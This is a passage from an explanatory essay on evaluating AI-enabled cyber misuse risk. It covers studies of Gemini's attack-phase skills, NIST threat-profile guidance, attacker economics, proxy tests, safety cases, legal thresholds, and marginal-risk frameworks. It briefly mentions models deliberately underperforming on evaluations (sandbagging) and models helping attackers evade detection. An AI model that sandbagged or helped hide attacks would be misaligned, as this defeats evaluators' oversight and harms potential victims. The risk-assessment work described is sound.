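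They chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Their abstract mentions seven archetypes, but the paper describes six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (inserting database commands into a website's input) and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws.

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks. They divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. For each phase, they considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. The phases that attackers find hardest also give defenders the best chance of stopping them.

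They then worked with outside organisations to write 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The challenges were new so that a model could not have seen the answers during training. In each one, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, using up to 30 commands. In the fourth stage, they tested the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from around the start of 2025.

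Gemini solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once. It solved both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones and four of the 28 medium ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report no success on the 12 hard ones, but their list of solved challenges includes a hard one that the model completed in 10% of attempts. The model succeeded in 16% of all 1,270 attempts.

| Skill tested | Share of challenges solved |
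|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and hiding traces | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a serious one. It often mistyped commands or used options that didn't exist, and these mistakes were more likely to ruin a long task than a short one. It also fell back on generic plans, or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. They judged that AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale, but had not yet changed what attacks were possible.

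They emphasise the high score for avoiding detection because most AI tests concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, developers have been testing the wrong part of the attack. But they also say that the detection tasks usually needed shorter sequences of exact commands. The model may have done well because the tasks were short, so the result is only weak evidence that AI is especially good at hiding.

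The scores also went out of date quickly. Exploiting flaws was Gemini's weakest area, but by 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was producing hundreds of working Firefox exploits in Anthropic's tests. The analysis of bottlenecks should last longer than any one model's results, since it describes what attackers find hard. But it will also need revision, because once a model makes one step easy, another step becomes the bottleneck.

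A more basic problem is that Rodriguez and colleagues set out to measure cost but mostly measured success. They propose combining the tests into a "cost differential score", but their results section gives the share of challenges solved and a chart of where costs might fall. Converting "solves 30% of malware challenges" into a sum of money requires knowing what attackers now pay for malware and how much of that work the challenges represent. Their 12,000 records also contain only attempts that Google noticed, so they omit anyone who quietly runs another company's model at home.

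### When a small target becomes worth attacking

Attackers' costs determine who becomes a victim. NIST advises developers to look for targets that skilled attackers now ignore because the return is too low, but that automation might make worthwhile.

In an invented example, a criminal could make $2,000 by breaking into a dentist's computer system. Such attacks succeed 5% of the time, so each attempt brings in $100 on average. Skilled labour costs $500 per target, so the criminal loses an average of $400 per attempt and has no financial reason to attack dentists.

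Now suppose that a model does most of the skilled work and the cost falls to $20 per target. The expected takings are still $100, so the attacker now expects to make $80 per attempt, or $800,000 across 10,000 dentists. Only the attacker's costs have changed; no product has gained a new feature, and the dentists' systems are no weaker than before.

Expected profit is the success rate times the value of the target, minus the cost of an attempt. An attack breaks even when the success rate equals the cost divided by the value. For the dentists, the break-even rate is 25% with skilled labour and 1% with the model.

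| Success rate | Expected takings | Profit at $500 per target | Profit at $20 per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10 | −$490 | −$10 |
| 1% | $20 | −$480 | $0 |
| 5% | $100 | −$400 | $80 |
| 25% | $500 | $0 | $480 |
| 30% | $600 | $100 | $580 |

The model puts dentists in danger only if the attack's success rate is between 1% and 25%. Below 1%, the attack loses money even with cheap labour. This could easily happen, because an automated attacker may succeed much less often than the expert it replaces. Above 25%, dentists were already worth attacking, and the model only increases the profit. An assessor who knows that the cost has fallen but doesn't know the success rate can't tell which case applies.

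The same formula shows which other targets are at risk. At a success rate of 5%, a criminal who pays $500 per attempt needs targets worth at least $10,000 to break even, while one who pays $20 needs targets worth only $400. Targets between those values, which might include many small businesses and private individuals, become worth attacking for the first time.

Other costs, such as the cost of collecting the ransom, can spoil the criminal's plan. If a person still has to spend $1,600 worth of time negotiating each ransom, a successful attack leaves only $400, and the criminal just breaks even. A large upfront cost can also rule out criminals who can't work at scale. For example, one who spends $40,000 building a harness must attack 500 dentists to earn it back.

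This example also shows a weakness in multiplying the existing damage. If nobody attacks dentists today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by 1.25 still gives zero. NIST hints at the problem when it remarks that cheap attacks may attract more attackers, but no multiplier can solve it. For crimes that do not yet pay, an assessor has to start from the attacker's costs and income.

One of the better arguments for starting from the adversary is that an assessor can work out whether an attack would be profitable without imagining how a criminal thinks. The assessor can estimate the attack's cost and success rate from tests, and get a rough idea of what a target is worth from crime records. But this calculation only works for attackers who want money. A state that wants to damage a hospital, or someone who acts out of hatred, won't stop because the attack loses money.

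### Can assessors stand in for adversaries?

Critics can reply that even the best profile needs someone to test it, and that a developer's staff are not criminals, spies or terrorists. NIST concedes most of this in its guidelines, which list the difficulty of emulating threat actors among the main challenges, since a developer may lack the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a real attacker has. Some realistic tests would also be dangerous or unethical, and information about the most serious threats may be closely guarded.

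NIST suggests that developers compensate by hiring testers with the right expertise, giving them a clear goal and rewarding them for reaching it. Developers should also compare the testers' skills, time and resources with those of the actor in the profile. If the testers fall short, developers can make the task easier by giving them greater access to the model or splitting a difficult job into parts. If the real task is too dangerous to test, the safer substitute should be at least as easy, so that failure on it is evidence that the real task would fail too.

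Developers can also leave a margin of safety by treating the real risk as somewhat higher than the estimate. NIST recommends a larger margin when the harm would be severe or the evidence is poor. The margin should allow for the better ways to use the model, and the new ways around its safeguards, that attackers may find after release.

These measures work well when the developer knows roughly what the testers lack. If a gang would spend six months on an attack and the testers have two weeks, extra access can make up some of the difference. The measures work less well when the developer doesn't know what the adversary has, as with a secretive state, because the developer can't tell how much help the testers need. Motivation is even harder to reproduce, because testers stop when their contract ends and real attackers may keep going.

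Another option is to rely less on imitation and watch what people do. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to impersonate others and produce fake news and spam, although no product then offered these uses. In February, OpenAI released only a small version. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

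Critics could take the lack of visible misuse as proof that OpenAI had worried about nothing, and supporters could reply that the delay gave people time to prepare. The outcome fits both accounts, as well as a third in which GPT-2 didn't write well enough to save a propagandist much money. OpenAI had described plausible ways to misuse the model, but nobody could tell from this outcome whether the adversaries were absent, uninterested or hard to detect.

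NIST still recommends releasing models in stages, because limited use can provide real evidence at less risk. It warns that a developer who publishes a model's weights can do very little to take them back. Staging therefore helps most while the developer controls access and can see how people use the model. An adversary who waits for the final stage won't show up in the evidence from the earlier ones.

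The hardest problem is an adversary nobody has listed. Giving testers more time, easier tasks and wider margins improves the assessment only of profiles that already exist. NIST tells developers to keep adding profiles as research and monitoring reveal new kinds of misuse, but monitoring reveals a new kind of misuse only after somebody has tried it. This may be tolerable for ordinary cybercrime, where attacks are common and most do limited damage, so developers can learn from the early ones. A biological attack could do enormous damage the first time, and developers would have had almost no past cases to help them write the profile beforehand.

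## The case for measuring proxies before any application exists

Nobody can build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, and a developer that waits for the first attack will learn the answer too late to prevent it. Testers can rehearse much of a cyberattack, but even they can't lock a working hospital out of its records. People who favour proxies therefore measure something safer and use the result to infer the risk of harm.

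A proxy may be an older model, a harmless task, a volunteer who plays the criminal, or the amount of computing used in training. None of these requires a finished product, and a developer can measure some of them before the new model exists. But in each case, someone also has to show that the proxy resembles the real thing closely enough.

### Forecasting from similar models

Suppose the developer that supplies the email company plans to train a more capable model and wants to know what criminals might do with it, but has nothing to test yet. NIST recommends starting with proxy models, those already in use whose abilities are likely to be similar. The best proxies are widely used and closely studied.

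The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse these models, how much the models help with harmful or dual-use work in practice, and how well their safeguards hold. It then adjusts for expected differences between these models and the new one, such as a larger training budget. Finally, it states how uncertain the forecast is, based on how similar the models are and how good the evidence is. Less similar models can be useful too. If a much weaker model already helps people write malware, the developer should prioritise testing the new model for that ability.

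Some invented figures show how hard the adjustment is. The current model solves 30% of a set of hacking puzzles, and over a year the developer closed 50 accounts for using it to look for flaws in other people's software. The new model will probably solve 60% of the puzzles, but the number of such accounts might not double to 100. Misuse may hardly increase if neither model is good enough to be worth a gang's time, or it may rise tenfold if the new model can find flaws without expert help. The 50 accounts are also only the ones the developer caught, and the number might be low because the safeguards were good rather than because the model was weak.

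NIST recommends that developers keep measuring, for example by letting experts experiment with unfinished versions of the model. If the forecast doesn't rule out a need for stronger safeguards, developers should test the model more often during development and plan for those safeguards. NIST also recommends that they document which proxy models they used and how they expected the new model to differ, so that someone can check the forecast later.

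Once the new model exists, its developer can assess its risk by comparing it with a proxy model. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives people substantial help with making viruses. Another developer finds that its model B scores much lower than A on questions about fixing laboratory problems and concludes that B's risk is manageable. A small company without a laboratory could afford this comparison.

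However, the argument would be more convincing if the studies had found A to be harmless. A model weaker than a harmless one is probably harmless too, but a model can be much weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The method is also of little use to a company whose model scores higher than any that researchers have studied, and people worry most about such models.

### Five relations between a test and the harm

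NIST sorts tests by how they relate to the misuse they represent.

| Relation | What the test involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the same task the attacker would do | Breaking into a real computer system with permission |
| Safe proxy | A safer version that needs the same abilities | Helping someone make a harmless biological agent similar to a dangerous one |
| Subtask | One step of the harmful task | Finding and fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware |
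| Similar skills | A different task that experts think needs similar abilities | Helping scientists with ordinary laboratory work |
| Simpler task | A loosely related task that experts are confident is much easier | Spotting security flaws in short pieces of code |

A test that closely matches a real attack can support a direct estimate of what the model would do in an attacker's hands, while a test of similar skills mostly supports comparisons between models. Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must find a hidden piece of text. NIST points out that these are smaller than real systems and are designed to be solvable and entertaining. Solving 60% of them therefore doesn't mean a model has a 60% chance of breaking into a hospital's systems. But if it solves fewer than a model that is already public, it's unlikely to be much better than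 that model at finding real flaws.

Tests that closely match the real task are easier to arrange in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can give a model real programs with known flaws, or an isolated network to attack, without harming anyone. Carlini and colleagues' Firefox tests were close to the real task in this way. A comparable biological test needs a specialised laboratory and must follow strict safety rules, so NIST treats subtasks and tests of similar skills as the next best option. Simpler tasks are often of little use in biology because the best models already match human experts on many of them.

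A safe proxy can leave out an important step of the dangerous task. A volunteer may be able to order a harmless virus from a catalogue, while suppliers would ask questions about a dangerous one. The experiment then tests the laboratory work but not whether the volunteer could buy the dangerous virus. NIST recommends asking scientific and security experts whether the proxy is comparable to the dangerous task, writing down the assumptions, and using several proxies.

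NIST also suggests basing quick tests on longer, more demanding ones. A developer might run a laboratory study once a year, identify which abilities determined success or failure, and write a set of questions about those abilities. It could then test each new model with these questions in an afternoon.

### Volunteers in place of novice adversaries

In an uplift study, both the participants and the task are proxies. If the threat profile describes an amateur, the participants should be amateurs. NIST advises organisers to test participants' skills on the first day instead of relying on their claims, give them time to learn how to use the model, and stop the groups from sharing information. If a real attacker would have weeks and the study lasts a few hours, the organisers can make the task smaller.

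Participants may get only a goal and have to work out the rest, or they may get instructions with deliberate mistakes to find and fix. In the laboratory, they need time for several attempts, because people typically improve a great deal after their first failures. NIST also recommends looking closely at the best performers. The average improvement may be small even if the model has made a few people much more capable.

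A reassuring result is weaker evidence when the study is small. If none of 20 novices completes the task with the model's help, the true success rate could still be about 14%, since a rate that high would produce 20 failures in a row about one time in 20. To lower this upper limit to 1%, the organisers would need about 300 novices, and all of them would have to fail. Even 1% might be too high for a task such as making a dangerous virus, because about ten of every thousand people who tried would succeed.

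### What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose the harmful task is to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's record system, which has a million lines of code. An easier test is to show the model twenty lines and ask what is wrong with them. A model that fails this test is unlikely to manage the whole system, but passing it doesn't show much, because plenty of students could pass too.

A harder test might require a model to break into a modern web browser, which large teams of engineers defend. A model that succeeds can probably break into a hospital's systems too, but one that fails may still be able to attack an old record system that nobody has updated for years.

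| | Model fails | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test is easier than the real task | Good evidence that it lacks the ability | Little evidence either way |
| Test is harder than the real task | Little evidence either way | Good evidence that it has the ability |

This reasoning depends on knowing which task is easier for the model. People often judge this by how long a human expert would take, and NIST suggests that a model which can't solve puzzles that experts finish quickly is unlikely to do real work that takes experts much longer. But different things are difficult for models than for people. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed two of Rodriguez and colleagues' eight easy challenges but, according to their list of solved challenges, completed a hard one. Someone who saw only the two failures would have underestimated the model.

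The same logic explains NIST's rule that a red team's proxy task must be at least as easy as the real harm. The comparison has to include the difficulty that safeguards add. For instance, the team might have to make the model write an attack on a well-known practice program. The programming is easier than in a real attack, but the developer's classifier recognises the program and blocks every request. A criminal who asks about obscure hospital software might still get through, so the team's failure would not show that the criminal would fail.

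Easy proxies will also produce false alarms, because a team can succeed at one without being able to do any real damage. NIST accepts this and suggests using cheap tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then more expensive and precise tests if the results are worrying or unclear. This saves a lot of money as long as models fail the cheap tests, but when a model passes all of them, the developer has to pay for the expensive ones too.

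### Why good results on the parts can mislead

Testers can check subtasks one at a time without carrying out the attack. But the results are easy to misread, because a model that usually succeeds at each step may still usually fail at the whole attack. If an attack on a hospital has five independent steps and the model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it will complete all five only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time.

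If the model can try each step twice, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. The chance of completing all five steps then rises to 0.96⁵, or 82%. So the same test results could mean that the attack usually fails or that it usually works, depending on whether the first mistake alerts the hospital.

Averages can hide an even bigger difference. The table compares this model with one that is nearly perfect at four of the steps and very bad at the other.

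| | 80% at every step | 99% at four steps, 5% at one |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per step | 80% | 80% |
| Whole attack, one try per step | 33% | 5% |
| Whole attack, two tries per step | 82% | 10% |
| Whole attack, one try per step, with a human expert who never fails doing the worst step | 41% | 96% |

NIST says that weak performance on one subtask can be a strong sign that a model will do badly at the whole task. That is true of a model that does well on every subtask but one, if it works alone or helps an amateur who can't do that subtask either. But a gang with an expert in that subtask would much prefer this model to one that scores 80% on every subtask. The assessor can't tell which model is more dangerous without knowing who will use it.

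The steps of a real attack are seldom independent. A model that misunderstands the network at the start may make the same mistake on every attempt, so retries won't help much. It may also do well at every step on the systems it understands and badly at every step on the others, so that the whole attack succeeds nearly 80% of the time. Testers can find out how the steps affect each other only by running them together, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it let Mythos Preview attack networks in several stages.

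### A safety case built on proxy tasks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could set out the whole argument from a possible harm to a test result. Nuclear operators and railways already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. This template makes an inability argument, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards.

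The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. It can't design tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may spread faster than the developer can react, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product.

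For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical person with no security training wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level.

The developer then needs proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them. To decide which scores are worrying, the developer has to know how well people do without the model. Suppose untrained people with a search engine solve 10% of the flaw-finding challenges, and apprentices solve 40%. The claim passes this test if untrained people reach 20% with the model's help, but fails if they reach 45%.

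The developer should also test the model working by itself, because an attacker with some programming skill might build a harness that gets better results from it than a person typing questions would. The template then requires evidence that testers elicited the model's best performance. The testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training on a separate practice set until the gains become small, and let independent reviewers read the records.

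Goemans and colleagues call the possible faults in such an argument "defeaters" and include them in the template. A developer that wants to release its model may choose challenges the model is bad at. A state may have a private collection of software flaws that the testers lack, and could train the model on it. The model might also deliberately do badly (sandbagging), though Goemans and colleagues considered the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of this.

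The template tells developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because it assumes that a model which can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption seems particularly doubtful. A model could fail to help beginners, who may not notice when it is wrong, and still be valuable to experts, who can discard its bad suggestions and use the good ones. Goemans and colleagues also admit that their framework for uplift needs to cover larger or more frequent attacks as well as more skilled attackers. The result would not change if a gang that already knows how to attack dentists could now attack ten times as many.

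The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest replacing this with probabilities. That would make many safety cases look weaker. If an argument depends on six independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, it can be only 53% sure that they are all true. If one of them is false, the model may still be safe, but the argument no longer proves it.

The inability argument no longer works for the most capable models. Mythos Preview, for example, has written working exploits for a major browser, so its developer can hardly claim that it is unable to help attackers. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold, or that the model will reliably behave well despite its abilities. Both arguments need evidence other than a low test score. But inability arguments may still work for weaker models, and for dangerous abilities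 that the best models don't yet have.

### Computing power and purpose in the law

Thresholds also rely on proxies. The simplest proxy for danger is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and multiply the result by six. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

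That is just below the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce any risks on a European scale, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

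California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, and counts later rounds of training toward it. Developers above the threshold must publish certain information when they release a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These developers choose their own capability thresholds.

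Computing power is easy to measure and leaves little room for dispute, so it is a convenient trigger for closer inspection, but it is a poor measure of danger. NIST says that computing power, data and model size can be useful guides but have limited precision and an uncertain relationship to capabilities and misuse. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power may differ greatly in what they can do, and a better harness can improve a model's performance without further training.

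The AI Act also has rules that depend on the application. Software that sorts job applicants can be "high-risk" because of its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind, even if the model inside is small. These rules probably wouldn't cover the email assistant, since sorting mail and booking meetings aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The company behind a harmless product like this doesn't have to answer for every possible use of the model. But the model's developer could still have duties because of what the model can do, even if the product is harmless.

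### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have written their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in companies' published frameworks. The table paraphrases three of them in their 2025 versions.

| Framework | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
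| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal |
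| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 | None given | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

These documents change often. Anthropic replaced its policy with a rewritten version 3.0 in February 2026.

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it is much harder to apply. Jackson and colleagues criticise vague words such as "significant" and "meaningful". Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model gives "sufficient" help. Some frameworks also don't specify whether they mean the model by itself, used by a beginner or used by an expert. As the uneven model above shows, this choice can change the result completely.

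Some companies have tried to be more exact. Magic, which builds coding models, includes in its threshold a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find unknown flaws or break into critical infrastructure. One of Meta's thresholds refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on important tasks. It later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

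A numerical score makes disagreements easier to settle, but relying on a single cut-off is still a problem. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it solves at least half of 100 challenges. If one model solves 49 and another solves 51, the developer would treat the first as safe and the second as dangerous, even though chance alone could easily account for the difference. Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cut-offs like this because they don't account for uncertainty and are hard to adjust when new evidence arrives.

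They also think companies pay too much attention to spectacular new attacks, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended corporation. Ordinary attacks may become steadily cheaper and more common without any model reaching the threshold its developer has set for extraordinary ones.

### Replacing the single line with a network

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to estimate how likely a harm is. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others, and each variable has a set of probabilities. The variables might include how convincing a model's phishing emails are, who has access to the model, and how well companies detect phishing. New evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the rest.

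A very small network with invented figures shows how this works. The harm is a doubling of successful phishing attacks within a year. It depends on whether a new model can write convincing emails to particular employees and whether email filters adapt quickly. The analysts think the first is 30% likely and the second 60% likely. The table gives the chance of the harm in each case.

| | Filters adapt quickly | Filters adapt slowly |
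|---|---|---|
| Model can write convincing emails | 20% | 70% |
| Model can't write convincing emails | 5% | 10% |

To get the overall risk, the analysts weight each figure by the chance of its case, assuming that the model's ability and the speed of the filters are independent:

(0.3 × 0.6 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.70) + (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05) + (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.169, or about 17%.

The developer now gives the model a proxy test. A model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time, by luck or through an easier skill. The chance that the model has the ability and passes is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance that it lacks the ability and passes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If it passes, the probability that it has the ability is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, and the overall risk rises from 17% to 29%. If it fails, the risk falls to 9%.

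The network also shows how much the risk after a given test result depends on other factors. When the model passes, the risk is 50% if the filters adapt slowly and 15% if they adapt quickly. A company or government could use these estimates to decide whether better filters would do more good than tighter limits on the model. A single capability threshold would show only whether the model passed or failed.

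But the network can't improve a bad proxy. If capable models passed the test 60% of the time and incapable ones 40%, a pass would raise the estimated risk only from 17% to 20%. Somebody still has to measure how closely the test tracks the ability, because the network will produce an estimate even if those pass rates are guesses.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are hard to find. They suggest combining test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion, giving more weight to more confident experts. But there is little data on attacks that use AI, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate a threat because they sell protection against it. The networks also simplify reality, and someone has to keep revising their structure as attackers change their methods. Other fields use such networks despite similar problems, for example to study rare ship collisions.

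Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a network by giving it the information available before a known attack and seeing whether it would have predicted what happened. They mention two campaigns in 2025 in which attackers used Anthropic's models. Checking against real attacks would be a much better test than asking experts whether the diagram looks right, but two attacks are far too few to show whether a forecast of 29% is accurate. Even if it were accurate, a developer couldn't tell from it whether 29% is too high, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics.

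## The case for counting only the harm a model adds

A forecast of harm doesn't show how much of that harm would happen anyway. In the invented phishing example, the risk was 29% after the model passed its test, but it would have been 7% even if the model couldn't write convincing emails, so the marginal risk is 22 percentage points.

People who take this view count only those 22 points against the model, and they give more weight to evidence of what adversaries do than to test scores. If the gang that wants to attack the hospital can already find the flaw with free software, a model that finds the same flaw changes very little, however well it does on hacking puzzles.

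### Six steps for working out what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step framework. They compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models or older technology such as web search. The table shows how they applied the steps to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
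|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools to find flaws | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies use layers of security, hunt for their own flaws and reward people who report them | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
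| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with open models | Real incidents, and models that let non-experts make images of a chosen person |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | Difficult, since the models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can remove versions made for this purpose |
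| 6. State assumptions and uncertainty | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing the models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake intimate images. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, but a software company can use one to protect itself, while the victim of a fake image gains nothing from having the same software. The framework therefore doesn't automatically favour release.

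They also used it to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. A common gap was the comparison with existing tools. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so can the internet, and two studies from 2024 found that the models of the time didn't significantly improve access to it. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

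Their verdict on software flaws depends heavily on the assumption in the last row of the table. Anthropic tried to make that assumption true in 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. It also warned that attackers could benefit in the short term if AI developers released such models carelessly. So a verdict of "low" from early 2024 doesn't settle the question for the models of 2026.

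Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their framework. It doesn't compare a model's benefits with its risks, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release the model. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What the framework's authors say now

Seven of the 25 authors returned to the subject with other researchers in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. They again favour a focus on marginal risk, but warn that companies can exploit demands for evidence, as tobacco companies did when they used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises policymakers to base their decisions on marginal risk.

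In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor later argued more broadly that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to adapt as problems appear. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they should have made clearer that resilience helps with diffuse risks as well as possible catastrophes.

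*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarizes one from May 2025 as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". It also lists a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". Mythos Preview's sudden improvement at writing Firefox exploits challenges the claim about thresholds but doesn't refute it, because a jump in test results doesn't necessarily mean a jump in harm.

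### Existing attackers and newcomers

An invented example shows how to calculate marginal risk. Suppose 200 actors attempt an attack each year and 1% succeed, giving 2 expected successes. A new model raises the success rate to 1.5% and leads another 100 actors to try. The expected number of successes is now 300 × 1.5% = 4.5, so the model adds an expected 2.5 successful attacks a year.

| Source of the added harm | Calculation | Added successes |
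|---|---|---|
| Existing actors succeed more often | 200 × (1.5% − 1%) | 1 |
| Newcomers start trying | 100 × 1.5% | 1.5 |

Records of past misuse can help with the first row, because they may show how many actors there are and how often they succeed. But they leave out the newcomers, who haven't tried anything yet, so an assessor who relied on the records alone would miss 60% of the added harm.

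The estimate is also most sensitive to guesses about the newcomers. If they are less skilled and only 0.5% of them succeed, they add half an attack rather than 1.5. If there are 400 of them instead of 100, and they succeed as often as everyone else, they add six. A capability test may help estimate the success rate, but not how many people will try.

Even the risk without a model may be hard to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating that risk first, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then adding the language model's effect. This works best for common crimes with good records. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, calls it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even for someone who could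 predict perfectly how well future models will perform.

### When criminals don't need the help

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that security researchers too often treat a high test score as proof of danger. Their framework starts with a specific way to misuse a model, then considers how capable the model is, whether adversaries would adopt it, and how much damage they would do.

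Adversaries are more likely to adopt a model that cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, requires little skill, or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

Phishing is their main example of an ability that has proved less dangerous than it seems. Models write good phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names.

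If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing emails probably wasn't their bottleneck. Suppose a campaign takes 20 hours, including one hour to write the email. A model that writes it instantly saves 5% of the work. In the working notes *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė credits this point to Swanda, the security specialist of the two.

Scammers may not want fluent writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails easy to recognise as scams, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

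They admit that criminals may be slow to adopt the technology. The figures also count attacks rather than losses, so better emails could have fooled more people without changing the totals. The phishing data is a good reason to doubt predictions based only on writing ability, but it doesn't prove that models have made no difference.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda think researchers have made this mistake before. A 2013 paper showed that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier misidentify it. Other papers have cited it more than 18,000 times, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the mathematical version of this attack to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

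### Chatbots as hacking assistants

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested their framework on a scenario in which attackers ask a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 requests based on known attack techniques, such as a request for how to search part of a Linux system for passwords and other secrets, and a second version of each that made the malicious purpose obvious. They checked the answers automatically by looking for expected phrases or running the model's code in an isolated environment.

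| Model | Answered when the purpose was obvious | Answered the neutral version | Correct on the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

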